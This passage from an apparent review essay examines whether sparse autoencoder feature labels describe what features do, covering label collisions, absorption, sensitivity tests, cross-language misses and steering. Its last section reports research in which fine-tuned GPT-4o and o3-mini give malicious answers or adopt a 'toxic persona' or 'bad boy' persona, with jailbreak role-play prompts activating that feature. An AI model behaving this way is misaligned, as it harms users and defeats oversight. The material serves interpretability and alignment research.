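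The pool also mixes many dictionaries, because each component of each layer has its own SAE. Someone who reads a label on Neuronpedia can see which SAE the feature belongs to, which removes much of the ambiguity. McCann's table places the 101 "plural nouns" features at 18 sites, where a site is one component of one layer, so each site has between five and six of them on average. Features within a single dictionary can also share a label, since all ten features labelled "she" are at the same site.

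Features in different layers may correctly share a label. A model could detect plural nouns in an early layer and carry that information through later layers, in which case the SAE at each layer should have a plural-noun feature. McCann accepts that some collisions are harmless for this reason.

The sample could also understate the problem. Each of the Gemma dictionaries has 16,384 features, so singling out one feature takes 14 bits rather than 9.50. Labelling the rest of a dictionary can only increase the number of features that share a given label. McCann's count also treats "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) as different labels, although they mean nearly the same thing.

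McCann expects machine-written labels to collide at least as often as these human ones, but hasn't measured how often they do. If a collision means identical wording, the expectation seems doubtful, because long labels are much less likely to match word for word. The human labels average three words, while the machine labels in Zhang and Wang's tests average 23. Two long labels with different wording can still each fit both features equally well, but counting identical labels would miss these cases.

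The 70% figure applies to a set of short names for features that the researchers picked because the features have related functions, so it isn't an estimate for a typical dictionary.

### Testing a label against similar features

Because ordinary detection can't reveal a shared label, McCann proposes two corrections.

The simpler correction divides a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label, so the score for "plural nouns" would be divided by 101. This is too crude to be of much use, because rewording "plural nouns" as "nouns in the plural" would remove the whole penalty without telling the reader anything new. The penalty also depends on how many features people happened to label.

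The other correction, discrimination scoring, tests whether a label distinguishes a feature from its closest neighbours. These are the features, for example the closest eight, that fire on the most similar sets of texts. For each neighbour, the method draws pairs of texts, one on which only the original feature fires and one on which only the neighbour does. A judge sees the original feature's label and estimates how likely that feature is to fire on each text. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the higher estimate to the text on which the original feature fires.

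Suppose one feature fires on plural nouns in algebra and its neighbour fires on plural nouns in legal documents. The label "plural nouns" fits both texts in every pair, so the judge can only guess and the score will be about 0.5. The label "plural nouns in algebra" should score close to 1. Unlike the division by 101, this test rewards a label for adding the right detail but not for rewording alone. Paulo and colleagues similarly propose using texts from neighbouring features as silent examples, but this test gives a separate score for telling neighbours apart.

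McCann estimates that using eight neighbours and four pairs for each would take roughly 32 times as much computation as a single detection score. There are no results yet, so it is unknown how well today's labels would do.

Discrimination scoring also needs texts on which each feature fires without the other, and these can be scarce. In 15.3% of the pairs with similar directions that Zhang and Wang examined, one feature fired almost only where the other did too. The method would have few usable texts for these pairs, even though their differences are the ones a reader would most need to know.

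## Features that stay silent on cases their label covers

A feature's activating examples can't show which cases the feature misses, because they include only texts on which it fired. Suppose a feature labelled "violent content" fires on shootings and bombings but never on poisonings. The label would fit every activating example, so reading more of them would not reveal that the feature misses poisonings.

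Ordinary detection scores do little to reveal these misses, because few of the randomly chosen texts that don't activate the feature would involve violence. To find the misses, researchers have to collect texts that match the label and count how many activate the feature. That share is both the label's precision in predicting when the feature activates and the feature's recall as a detector of violence.

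### How a specific feature silences a general one

First letters are a convenient test of a label because nobody disputes which words begin with S. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined feature 6510 of Gemma 2 2B, which seems to detect these words. Its F1 on the task is 0.81, but it does not fire on "short". The information is in the model, since Gemma can spell the word and a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's activations) correctly classifies it as starting with S. Instead, feature 1085 fires on "short" and on variants such as "SHORT".

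To find out what feature 1085 was doing, Chanin and colleagues prompted Gemma to name the first letters of words and switched off one feature at a time. For "short", switching off feature 1085 hurt the correct answer far more than switching off any other feature. When they removed the "starts with S" component from the direction that feature 1085 adds and repeated the test, switching off the feature had no significant effect. So feature 1085 represents the word "short" and also carries the information that it starts with S. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption.

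The sparsity penalty rewards absorption, and their proof can be followed with two directions. Let s stand for "starts with S" and w for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. Other words that start with S give the activation x = s, while "short" gives x = s + w. In the dictionary a reader would expect, feature 1 detects s and adds s, and feature 2 detects w and adds w. Now change both features by an amount δ between 0 and 1:

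feature 1 detects s − δw and adds s

feature 2 detects w and adds w + δs

On other S words nothing changes, because feature 1 fires at strength 1 and feature 2 is silent. On "short", the two activations are

f₁ = (s − δw) · (s + w) = 1 − δ

f₂ = w · (s + w) = 1

and the rebuilt vector is

(1 − δ)s + (w + δs) = s + w

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the activations add up to 2 − δ, so the penalty is smallest when δ is 1. Feature 1 then does not fire on "short", and feature 2 adds both directions. If "short" makes up a share p of all tokens, full absorption lowers the average loss by λp, so the training objective favors it. Many SAEs force every added direction to have length 1. In those SAEs, feature 2 has to fire at √2, or about 1.41, to add both directions in full, which is still less than the total of 2 without absorption.

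The saving depends on "short" always occurring with "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with small SAEs trained on four artificial directions. The SAEs recovered all four when the directions occurred independently. But when one direction occurred only alongside another, the feature for the more general direction failed to activate whenever the more specific one was present.

Less tidy data led to partial absorption. When the specific direction occurred alone 5% of the time, the general feature still fired on joint cases, but at 0.67 instead of 1. When the general direction varied in strength, its feature fired at 0.22 on a typical joint case and not at all on weaker ones. An auditor who dismisses weak activations as noise would miss all the joint cases in the second experiment.

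Absorption is different from feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides a general feature into several specific ones. For example, one SAE for Gemma has a feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". A label can easily state either rule. But an accurate label for feature 6510 would have to read "starts with S, except 'short'" and list any other exceptions, which the activating examples don't show.

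Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active features. SAEs that cap the number of active features also show it, because absorption leaves room for another feature to be active. The true rate is probably higher than they measured, since they counted a case only if the general feature was completely silent and one other feature clearly dominated.

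All of this evidence from real models concerns first letters. The same incentive should apply to topics like "violent content", which covers stabbings and bombings much as "starts with S" covers "short", but how strongly it applies is an open question.

One SAE design, called Matryoshka, reduces absorption by nesting small dictionaries inside larger ones. The smallest dictionary has to rebuild the activation by itself, so a general feature in it has to fire on "short" even if a larger dictionary has a specific feature for that word. The design avoided absorption in a toy model in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that it substantially reduced absorption on Gemma 2 2B, though other problems remained. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes a drawback of the small inner dictionaries,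 which is that they have too few features and so mix correlated properties together.

### Testing features on new texts that resemble their examples

For most features there is no equivalent of a list of words starting with S. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, get around this by having a language model write new cases. They measure a feature's sensitivity in four steps:

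1. They collect 15 activating examples of the feature from 2 million tokens of text. Ten are the strongest, and the other five are a sample weighted towards strong activations.
2. GPT-4.1 mini reads the examples and writes ten new texts that follow the same pattern.
3. They run the new texts through the language model and the SAE, and check whether the feature fires.
4. The share of new texts on which it fires is its sensitivity.

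The procedure doesn't use a label, so a careless label can't lower the score. In early trials, also giving the writer an automatic label made its texts less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues think this is because such labels are sometimes too general.

The method was applied to a dictionary of a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Among 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of these (about 2% of the total) fired on at most a fifth. Most features did well, but a high score didn't guarantee it. The correlation between the interpretability score and the share of new texts a feature fired on was only 0.24.

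The 6% figure applies to a favourable selection of features. Tian and colleagues started with 10,000 features and filtered out 79% of them, including some that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples and others that often failed to fire on their own examples once these were shortened to about 20 tokens. The remaining features are fairly common and need little context, while a feature for deception might well be rare and need a lot of context.

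It is hard to tell how the excluded features would have scored. In 112 smaller SAEs, average sensitivity rose from 0.83 to 0.98 when Tian and colleagues removed the features that didn't fire on their own shortened examples. But those features are unlikely to fire on short new texts either, so the lower average may reflect the length of the texts.

A feature could also get a low score because GPT-4.1 mini wrote poor imitations of its activating examples. To check this, annotators compared texts with those examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts, though there were only 24 of these. Poor imitation therefore explains few of the failures, but it may matter more for the worst scores. Eight high-scoring features never fired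 on the new texts. For three of them, the texts tended to open with the words meant to activate the feature, which may have prevented it from firing.

Even if people can't tell the texts that activate a feature from those that fit its label but don't activate it, the feature may be following a narrower rule that they haven't noticed. For example, the feature labelled "English negative contractions using 'n't'" detected only "can't". Whether such a rule exists matters to someone trying to improve the label, but not to someone relying on the existing one, because the feature misses cases either way.

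Sensitivity also falls as dictionaries grow. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in dictionaries of a million. The decline remained after Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often features fire, and smaller SAEs of seven types, including Matryoshka, showed the same pattern. Absorption could explain the decline, because a larger dictionary has more specific features that can fire in place of general ones, but Tian and colleagues didn't measure how much it contributes.

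*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports another cause in TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring features on each input. A feature that ranks just above the cutoff can fall below it when the wording changes. In an SAE that kept 128 features, one feature ranked 128th on a sentence but 155th on a paraphrase. Features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time when the text was paraphrased, compared with 0.6% for those farthest above it.

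Huang, Jiang and colleagues attribute low sensitivity to the number of active features rather than the width of the dictionary. On GPT-2, raising that number from 32 to 128 lowered the sensitivity of less common features from 0.645 to 0.497, while making the dictionary four times as wide hardly changed it. In contrast, Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity fell as the dictionary grew wider and rose slightly with the number of active features.

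The results from Tian and colleagues are probably the better guide to large dictionaries. The GPT-2 experiment used at most 12,288 features and averaged the activations of all the tokens in a text before applying the SAE, which people don't normally do. Huang, Jiang and colleagues also changed the training so that features would stay above the cutoff when a text is reworded. This raised sensitivity on new texts from 0.467 to 0.555 for GPT-2 but didn't help on Gemma 2 9B.

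### The same sentence in another language or script

A label such as "diseases and conditions" doesn't mention a language, so a reader may assume that the feature responds to the topic in every language. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this assumption on features of Gemma 3 27B, using labels from Neuronpedia. The test used 300 sentences from news, educational and travel texts, in English, Russian and Serbian, with the Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic alphabets.

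Karne selected features that fired on both an original English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and kept those whose labels described content rather than spelling or language. The table shows the miss rate, which is the percentage of cases in which one of these features did not fire on another version of the same sentence. Claude Sonnet wrote the labels.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
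|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

At layer 53, the features missed 7.3% of the English paraphrases and an average of 30.1% of the Serbian versions. They do respond to content, since they were silent on about 95% of unrelated sentences at that layer. But their reliability depended more on the language at deeper layers.

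A gap between English and Serbian could come from the language, the wording, the word order or the script. Comparing Serbian in Cyrillic with Serbian in Latin letters isolates the script. A fixed rule converts Cyrillic letters to Latin ones without losing anything, so Karne could produce two versions with the same words, word order and meaning. Any gap between them must come from the letters or from how the model splits them into tokens.

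At layer 16 there was no clear difference, but at layer 53 the miss rate was 1.35 times as high in Cyrillic (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48). Token count is probably not the main cause. Cyrillic text takes about 15% more tokens, but that difference explained only about 3% of the variation in how much the active features overlapped between the scripts. Karne suggests that Gemma has seen less Serbian Cyrillic in training. This fits the order of the miss rates, but it is based on estimates of what is on the web, not on Gemma's training data.

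The comparison between English and Serbian is less reliable. Karne selected features that fired on the English and Russian versions, so these features were likely to fire on rewordings in those languages too. They weren't chosen this way for Serbian, so the fourfold gap is an upper bound. The comparison between scripts doesn't have this problem, because Karne didn't use either form of Serbian to select features.

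Karne also recorded only whether a feature fired on the last token of each sentence. A feature that fired on "stabbed" mid-sentence but not on the last token would count as a miss, although a monitor that reads every token would detect the firing. Different languages can also end the same sentence on different words, which may add to the gap between English and Serbian but can't explain the gap between the scripts, where the word order is identical.

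The most serious limitation is that the concept in the label was often absent from the missed sentences. Karne inspected 60 of the misses by hand and found the concept clearly present in only 42% of them, and at least partly present in 58%. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. Its silence on the Serbian Cyrillic version counted as a miss, even though the sentence wasn't about emergency preparedness. So the 30.1% measures how consistently features respond to versions of the same sentence, not how often a "violent content" feature would miss violence in Serbian. Estimating that would require knowing how often the concept was present in the sentences that the features caught, which Karne didn't check.

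### What a detector's silence is worth

Suppose someone uses a feature labelled "violent content" to screen texts. Let m be the share of violent texts on which it is silent, and a the share of other texts on which it fires. When the feature is silent, the odds that the text is violent change as follows:

odds after silence = odds before × m / (1 − a)

If false alarms are rare, a feature's silence multiplies the odds that a text fits the label by the miss rate. Karne's figures illustrate this, though they are not real miss rates for violence. If 1 text in 100 is violent and the feature misses 7.3% of violent texts, about 1 in 1,360 of the texts it is silent on will be violent. If it misses 34.6%, about 1 in 290 will be. In the second case, silence is only weak evidence that a text is not violent, because it reduces the odds of violence by a factor of less than three. The label is the same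 in both cases, so users can't tell from it which one applies.

A feature's silence across many conversations may add little evidence that the behavior it is labeled for is absent, because the misses described above are not random. Feature 6510, for example, misses "short" systematically. Suppose an auditor finds a "deception" feature silent in a thousand conversations, and the model was deceptive in 20 of them. If the feature missed 35% of deceptions at random, the chance of missing all 20 would be less than one in a billion. But if a more specific feature has absorbed the kind of deception that occurs in these conversations, the "deception" feature could be silent in all 20, and checking another thousand conversations of the same kind wouldn't help.

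Whether a feature's silence is a problem also depends on whether the user wants to know about the text or about the model. If Gemma doesn't register that a Serbian sentence is violent, the feature's silence is accurate about Gemma, but a content filter built on that feature would miss the sentence. Karne also raises the possibility that a more general feature fires instead. In that case, the model may still register some of the content, and the silence is misleading for both purposes.

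It is more reliable to run the feature on texts known to contain what its label describes, in the languages and formats the detector will be used on, and count the misses. This requires marked examples, which can also be used to train a linear probe. In the first-letter tests by Chanin and colleagues, no SAE did as well as the probes. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, compared the two methods at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, using kinds of data that neither method had been trained on. SAEs did worse there too, and the team gave this as one reason for making basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

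Goodfire, an interpretability company, reports a better result for SAEs. Probes trained on SAE features beat the other methods at finding personal data in text when they moved from artificial training data to real data, and they also did better in non-English settings. This is good evidence that SAE features contain useful information. But such a probe learns from marked examples which features to use and how much to weight each one, so its success doesn't show that a single feature, chosen by its label, would be a reliable detector.

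## Whether the label says what the feature does inside the model

Suppose a feature fires on every violent text and on nothing else. The label "violent content" would describe exactly when the feature fires, but the feature might still have no effect on what the model writes.

### Information a model contains and information it uses

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a small example of a value that predicts a model's output without affecting it. The model's activation has two coordinates that are always equal, (X, X), and the output is the second one. The first coordinate therefore predicts the output perfectly, but adding 1 to it alone leaves the output unchanged.

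Another model could output the first coordinate instead. The two models' records would be identical, however many were collected, but the same edit would change the new model's output by 1. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an edit moves the activation in a direction in which the recorded activations never vary, the records are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign.

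A labeller that works from activating examples has only text that activates the feature, usually without the model's outputs. These examples would look the same if no later layer used the feature, so a label written from them can't establish what the feature does inside the model.

### Swapping a neuron's activation between two prompts

In the same 2023 work that measured the precision and recall of GPT-4's neuron labels, Huang and colleagues also tested what the neurons do. They used interchange interventions, which they illustrate with a neuron labelled "years":

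1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run it on "The year after 2023 is", which it normally completes with 2024.
3. During the second run, replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
4. Check whether the model now answers 2001.

If the answer changes, the neuron passes the year on to the rest of the computation. If the answer is still 2024, the neuron doesn't carry the year in a way that affects this task, though it might affect another. The inserted value is one the neuron takes on a similar prompt, so the test disrupts the model less than setting the neuron to an arbitrary value would.

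Huang and colleagues chose tasks such as converting miles to kilometres, comparing years, changing the tense of a verb and naming capitals. Roughly 80,000 of GPT-2 XL's neurons had labels related to these tasks, about numbers, verbs, times or places. The researchers swapped many neurons at once and compared three ways of choosing them: by GPT-4's labels, by how closely a neuron's activation tracked the relevant words in the test prompts, and at random.

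Neurons chosen by GPT-4's labels changed the answers about as often as randomly chosen ones. Neurons chosen by labels about numbers did somewhat better than chance, but neurons chosen by correlation did far better on every task. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlations accounted for 80% of the effect.

This result more likely means that many of the labels were wrong about when the neurons fire than that firing patterns reveal nothing about a neuron's role. The correlation method also chose neurons by when they fire, and it worked. Huang and colleagues say the result is unsurprising given the labels' low precision and recall.

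The result is now mainly of historical interest. It concerns neurons, and no single neuron changed the model's behaviour on any task. SAE features are supposed to be better units, and later experiments intervened on them directly.

### Features that respond to a word and features that promote one

The last step of a language model multiplies the activation by a matrix W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score for coming next. The logit lens applies this step to a feature's direction d:

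token scores = W_U · LayerNorm(d)

LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model normally applies before this step. The highest-scoring tokens are those the feature would promote if its direction reached the end of the model unchanged.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, used this list of tokens to define two scores. The input score is the fraction of a feature's most strongly activating tokens that are also among the top 20 on its list. For the output score, they amplified the feature on the prompt "In my experience," and measured how much more probable the highest-ranked token on the list became. They sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In early layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores near zero. The reverse was true in late layers, and both scores were low in the middle layers.

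A feature in layer 8, for example, fires on "primary" and has the same word at the top of its list. Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is almost zero. A feature in layer 22 has "hair" at the top of its list, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by the right amount made the model write about a girl with messy hair.

Features rarely score high on both measures, partly because of how the scores are defined. A feature that fires on "trade" and promotes "war" has a clear trigger and a clear effect, yet its input score is 0 because the two words differ. To score high on both, a feature has to promote the word it has just seen, which is seldom useful to a language model. The result does show that a label naming the trigger is often a poor guide to the effect, especially in late layers, but not that features with clear triggers lack clear effects.

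This matters to people who use labels to choose features for steering, changing a feature's activation to influence what the model writes. Arad and colleagues report that dropping features with low output scores made steering two to three times as good on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. They were comparing their results with the benchmark's published SAE results, which their own features already beat without filtering. Filtering alone gave a smaller gain, raising the score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another.

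### Labels written from a feature's effects

If labels written from inputs miss a feature's effect, a labeller can work from the effect instead. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways to do this. VocabProj gives the labeller the top and bottom 50 tokens from the logit lens. TokenChange forces the feature to a high activation on 32 random snippets of text and gives the labeller the tokens whose scores changed most. Only TokenChange involves an intervention. VocabProj takes less compute, but it assumes that later layers leave the feature's direction mostly unchanged.

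They tested these labels and ordinary ones in two ways. In the input test, a language model writes five sentences that fit the label and five that don't, and the label passes if the feature fires more strongly on the sentences that fit. In the output test, the target model continues openings such as "I think" while the feature is amplified, then repeats this with each of two randomly chosen features. A judge then picks which of the three sets of texts matches the label, so guessing succeeds a third of the time.

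For SAE features from Gemma 2's main activations, ordinary labels passed the output test 49.2% of the time. Labels written from a feature's effects passed 56.5% of the time with VocabProj and 54.9% with TokenChange. Each figure has a margin of about 2 points. So ordinary labels carry some information about a feature's effects, and labels written from those effects are only moderately better. The test is fairly easy, though, because the two random features used for comparison are unlikely to resemble the one being tested.

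Combining input and output evidence helped more. On the input test, ordinary labels passed about 57% of the time, labels written from the two kinds of output evidence passed 53%, and labels written from both activating examples and output tokens passed 67%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared ordinary and VocabProj labels for 100 features, using labels that had passed both tests. In 41% of cases, the two labels had much the same meaning. In 23%, the VocabProj label named a more general concept, which could correct an ordinary label that was too narrow. In another 23%, the labels described different aspects that made sense together, and in 13% they had no clear connection.

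Gur-Arieh and colleagues' best example of two aspects that fit together is a feature that fires on text about business and competition and promotes words related to war. Neither aspect explains much alone, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". However, the researchers suspect that part of the gain on the input test arises simply because a longer label gives the sentence writer more chances to include a word that activates the feature.

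Labels written from a feature's effects don't require a corpus, so they can describe features that never fire in one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such "dead" features and tried up to 1,600 prompts on each, some written from the new labels and most assembled from tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. They got 62% of the features from Gemma's main activations to fire, but only 9% of those from its MLP layers, the parts of the network that contain its neurons. This is weak support for the labels, because sentences written from a label activated only 12% of the features that fired, whereas a single token after the start marker activated 73%.

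Tokens can also describe only some of the roles a feature might have. In shallow layers, according to *From Input to Output* (2026), the logit lens often just returns the tokens that activated the feature. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes features that affect attention, the mechanism by which a model draws information from earlier tokens. Such a feature can change which earlier tokens the model draws on without matching any recognisable word in the input or output. This may partly explain why features in the middle layers score low on both of Arad and colleagues' measures.

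### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues added a score for effects to their detection and fuzzing tests. For each feature, the labeller receives ten prompts with the tokens that became more probable when the feature was amplified, and summarises what the feature promotes. The target model then continues 30 other prompts, once normally and once with the feature amplified. A scorer, Llama 3.1 8B, estimates how probable the label is given each continuation:

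S = average of [log p(label | amplified text) − log p(label | normal text)]

If amplification makes the model write about fruit, the label "fruits and vegetables" becomes more probable and S is positive. Strong enough amplification makes any feature easy to label, because the model writes the same thing every time. Paulo and colleagues therefore amplify each feature until the model's predictions shift by a fixed amount, and compare scores only at equal shifts.

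One feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words about reputation. Its detection score is only 0.6 because it fires in many different contexts where such a word is likely to come next, and those contexts are hard to describe in a short label. Someone who looked only at that score might dismiss the feature as noise. Across features, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so some features that look uninterpretable from their inputs have effects that are easy to describe. Intervention scores were clearly lower for an untrained SAE and for labels shuffled between features.

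Amplifying each feature until it shifts the output by the same amount makes comparisons fair, but it also hides how much the feature normally matters. A feature that barely affects the output at its usual activation can still score high if its effect is easy to put into words once amplified. The output test from Gur-Arieh and colleagues sets its amplification in a similar way and has the same limitation.

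### Whether association predicts effect

Guo and colleagues measured how far a feature's association with a behaviour differs from its effect on that behaviour. They tested the statistical scores that researchers use to find the features behind a behaviour, such as correlations and linear probe coefficients, rather than written labels. They used SAEs for four models and eleven tasks, including capitals, antonyms and arithmetic. They chose features using 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on a separate set of 1,755.

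They compare a probe's prediction with what they call the attribution, which estimates an edit's effect from the model's own gradient:

attribution = average of (edit · gradient of the output)

The gradient lists how fast the output changes as each coordinate changes. In the example with two equal coordinates, the gradient is (0, 1). An edit of (1, 0) therefore has an attribution of 0, which is correct, while a probe on the first coordinate predicts a change of 1.

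The second column of the table gives the typical size of the attribution relative to the probe's coefficient for a small edit along the feature's direction. The last two columns show how often each method correctly predicted whether ablating a feature (setting it to zero) would raise or lower the output.

| Model | Attribution as a share of the probe's coefficient | Right direction, attribution | Right direction, probe |
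|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The probes look worse than a coin toss partly because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of no change as wrong. These probes read only the last token, so they predict no change for a feature that fires earlier in the prompt. The difference in size is large and doesn't depend on this counting rule. When the probes read an average over all positions, they still overstated the effects overall.

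In one example, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Switching off the feature that a statistical method ranked first for this task barely changed the probability. Switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, although this was a much smaller edit. So on this prompt, a feature that the method had linked to naming languages was slightly lowering the probability of the right answer. Guo and colleagues picked the example afterwards to illustrate the contrast, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

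A feature's association with a concept helps predict whether removing the feature will change the model's response, and checking its gradient as well helps further. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measured how often removing a set of 16 features changed a model's response to a statement. Removing random features changed the response to 0.7% of statements, compared with 6.8% for the features closest to a probe's direction and 12.1% for features that were both close to it and had large gradients. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass per prompt, so researchers with access to the model have little reason to rely on the label alone.

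*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) provides a different kind of guarantee. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal replace a model's activation with the SAE's rebuilt version and derive an upper limit on the original model's average prediction error. For three models the limit was low enough to be informative, which suggests that the SAE preserves much of the information needed for the model's predictions. But the guarantee covers the dictionary as a whole, so shuffling all the labels would leave it unchanged. The paper explicitly leaves aside the interpretability of single features.

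### From steering to meaning

The most vivid evidence for a feature's label comes from amplifying the feature and seeing the model start to talk about the subject the label names. This shows that adding the feature's direction at that strength can cause such talk. It doesn't establish that the feature represents that subject whenever it fires, which could be false in several ways.

The topic of the steered text may be a consequence of what the feature represents. When Arad and colleagues strongly amplified the "primary" feature, the model wrote "school school school". Someone who saw only this text would label the feature "school". But the feature fires on "primary", and the model was continuing as if that had been the previous word. Similarly, a feature with "contact" at the top of its list made the model write about lenses. In both cases, the steered text shows how the rest of the model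 uses the feature's information, which may differ from what the feature represents.

The strength of steering also matters, because what a feature does under heavy amplification is an unreliable guide to what it does at its usual strength. To compute the output score, Arad and colleagues add ten times the highest activation of any feature on the prompt, which is far outside the normal range for most features. Guo and colleagues tested how well effects at small steps predict effects at large ones. When they steered by a feature's highest observed activation, the attribution still predicted the direction of the effect for nearly all features. At five times that level, the actual effect per unit of steering differed from the attribution by more than half for most features.

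An intervention can also change the output by a route that the model never uses on ordinary text. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues, simplified here to two coordinates. The first coordinate is 1 when a text is about some topic and 0 otherwise, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on all ordinary text, but later layers would respond if it changed. Suppose a researcher takes the direction that points equally along both coordinates, and copies the part of the activation along it from a text on the topic, (1, 0), to another text, (0, 0). The result is (0.5, 0.5). The second coordinate is no longer 0, so the output changes. This makes it look as if the model uses the direction to handle the topic, but on ordinary text the second coordinate never changes and so carries no information about the topic to later layers.

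SAE features are partly protected against this, because a direction with a dormant part rebuilds ordinary activations badly. In the example, an SAE with only that direction would rebuild (1, 0) as (0.5, 0.5) at best. But Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs can score well on common tests even when their directions are far from ideal.

The effect of steering may also depend on the prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier work in which the same steering had different effects on different inputs, sometimes the opposite of the intended one. A demonstration on a few chosen prompts can't rule this out.

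Better evidence for a feature's role comes from text on which it fires naturally. Researchers can set it to zero there, or give it a value that it takes on another real text, as in an interchange intervention. They also need to keep the part of the activation that the SAE failed to capture. If f is the original list of feature activations and f′ the edited one, the edited activation should be

x′ = x + W_dec (f′ − f)

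Feeding the model only the rebuilt vector W_dec f′ + b_dec would also discard the part of the original vector that the features don't capture, which could change the output even if the edited feature does nothing. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping that part, making edits of the same size to other features, and checking for effects that the label doesn't predict.

How much of this is necessary depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to make a model write about hair only needs to know that amplifying the feature reliably does that, whatever else the feature does. But explaining why a model wrote something when nobody was steering it requires knowing what the feature was doing at the strength it had in that text.

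## Conclusions about AI models that rested on feature labels

Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and the technology company AE Studio have each used a few labelled features to explain how a language model behaves. They also changed the features' activations and measured the effects, so their findings don't depend on labels alone. The labels matter most in interpreting those effects.

### A "toxic persona" inside GPT-4o

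Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect by training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and looked for the features behind it.

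They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer. Using 44 questions that might draw out misaligned answers, they ranked the features by how much more active they became after the bad training. They steered with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. They labeled these ten only after selecting them, by reading the texts that activated each feature most and by using automatic explanations from o3, another OpenAI model.

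Wang and colleagues labelled the most effective feature "toxic persona". Steering the original GPT-4o towards it caused misaligned answers, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed those answers. They propose that GPT-4o learned many characters from its original training text, and that bad training on a narrow subject amplifies the malicious ones, which then affect its answers on every subject.

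Wang and colleagues chose the feature for its effect before they labeled it, so a wrong label would not change the finding that this direction controls misalignment. But their explanation in terms of characters depends on the label being right about the kind of thing the feature represents. It assumes that GPT-4o represents a type of character and not just, for example, a hostile tone.

There is some evidence that the feature represents a character rather than just a hostile tone. It fires on quotes from morally questionable people, though a hostile tone would also explain that. It also fires on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around safety training) that tell the model to play a role, which a hostile tone explains less well. The most independent evidence comes from the written reasoning of a different model, o3-mini, rather than from an SAE. After OpenAI rewarded o3-mini for bad answers,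 it sometimes mentioned adopting a "bad boy" persona.

However, the label describes only part of what changed. Steering with the feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, and no single feature reproduced the mix of bad behaviour seen in any of the misaligned models.

Wang and colleagues also propose using the feature as an early warning of misalignment. Its increase perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones, but this was partly because they had ranked features by their increase in nine of those misaligned models. Training on mixtures of good and bad data gave a better test. The feature became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, although those models still scored 0% on misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. An increase in the feature could therefore be a useful warning, but it doesn't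 establish that a model is misaligned.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public weights. Steering with single features raised misalignment to as much as 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models back almost to normal. The original result is therefore unlikely to have depended on one dictionary. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. These stories fit the persona explanation, but they would also fit features that represent villainy as a topic.

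### Whether a model recognises a test

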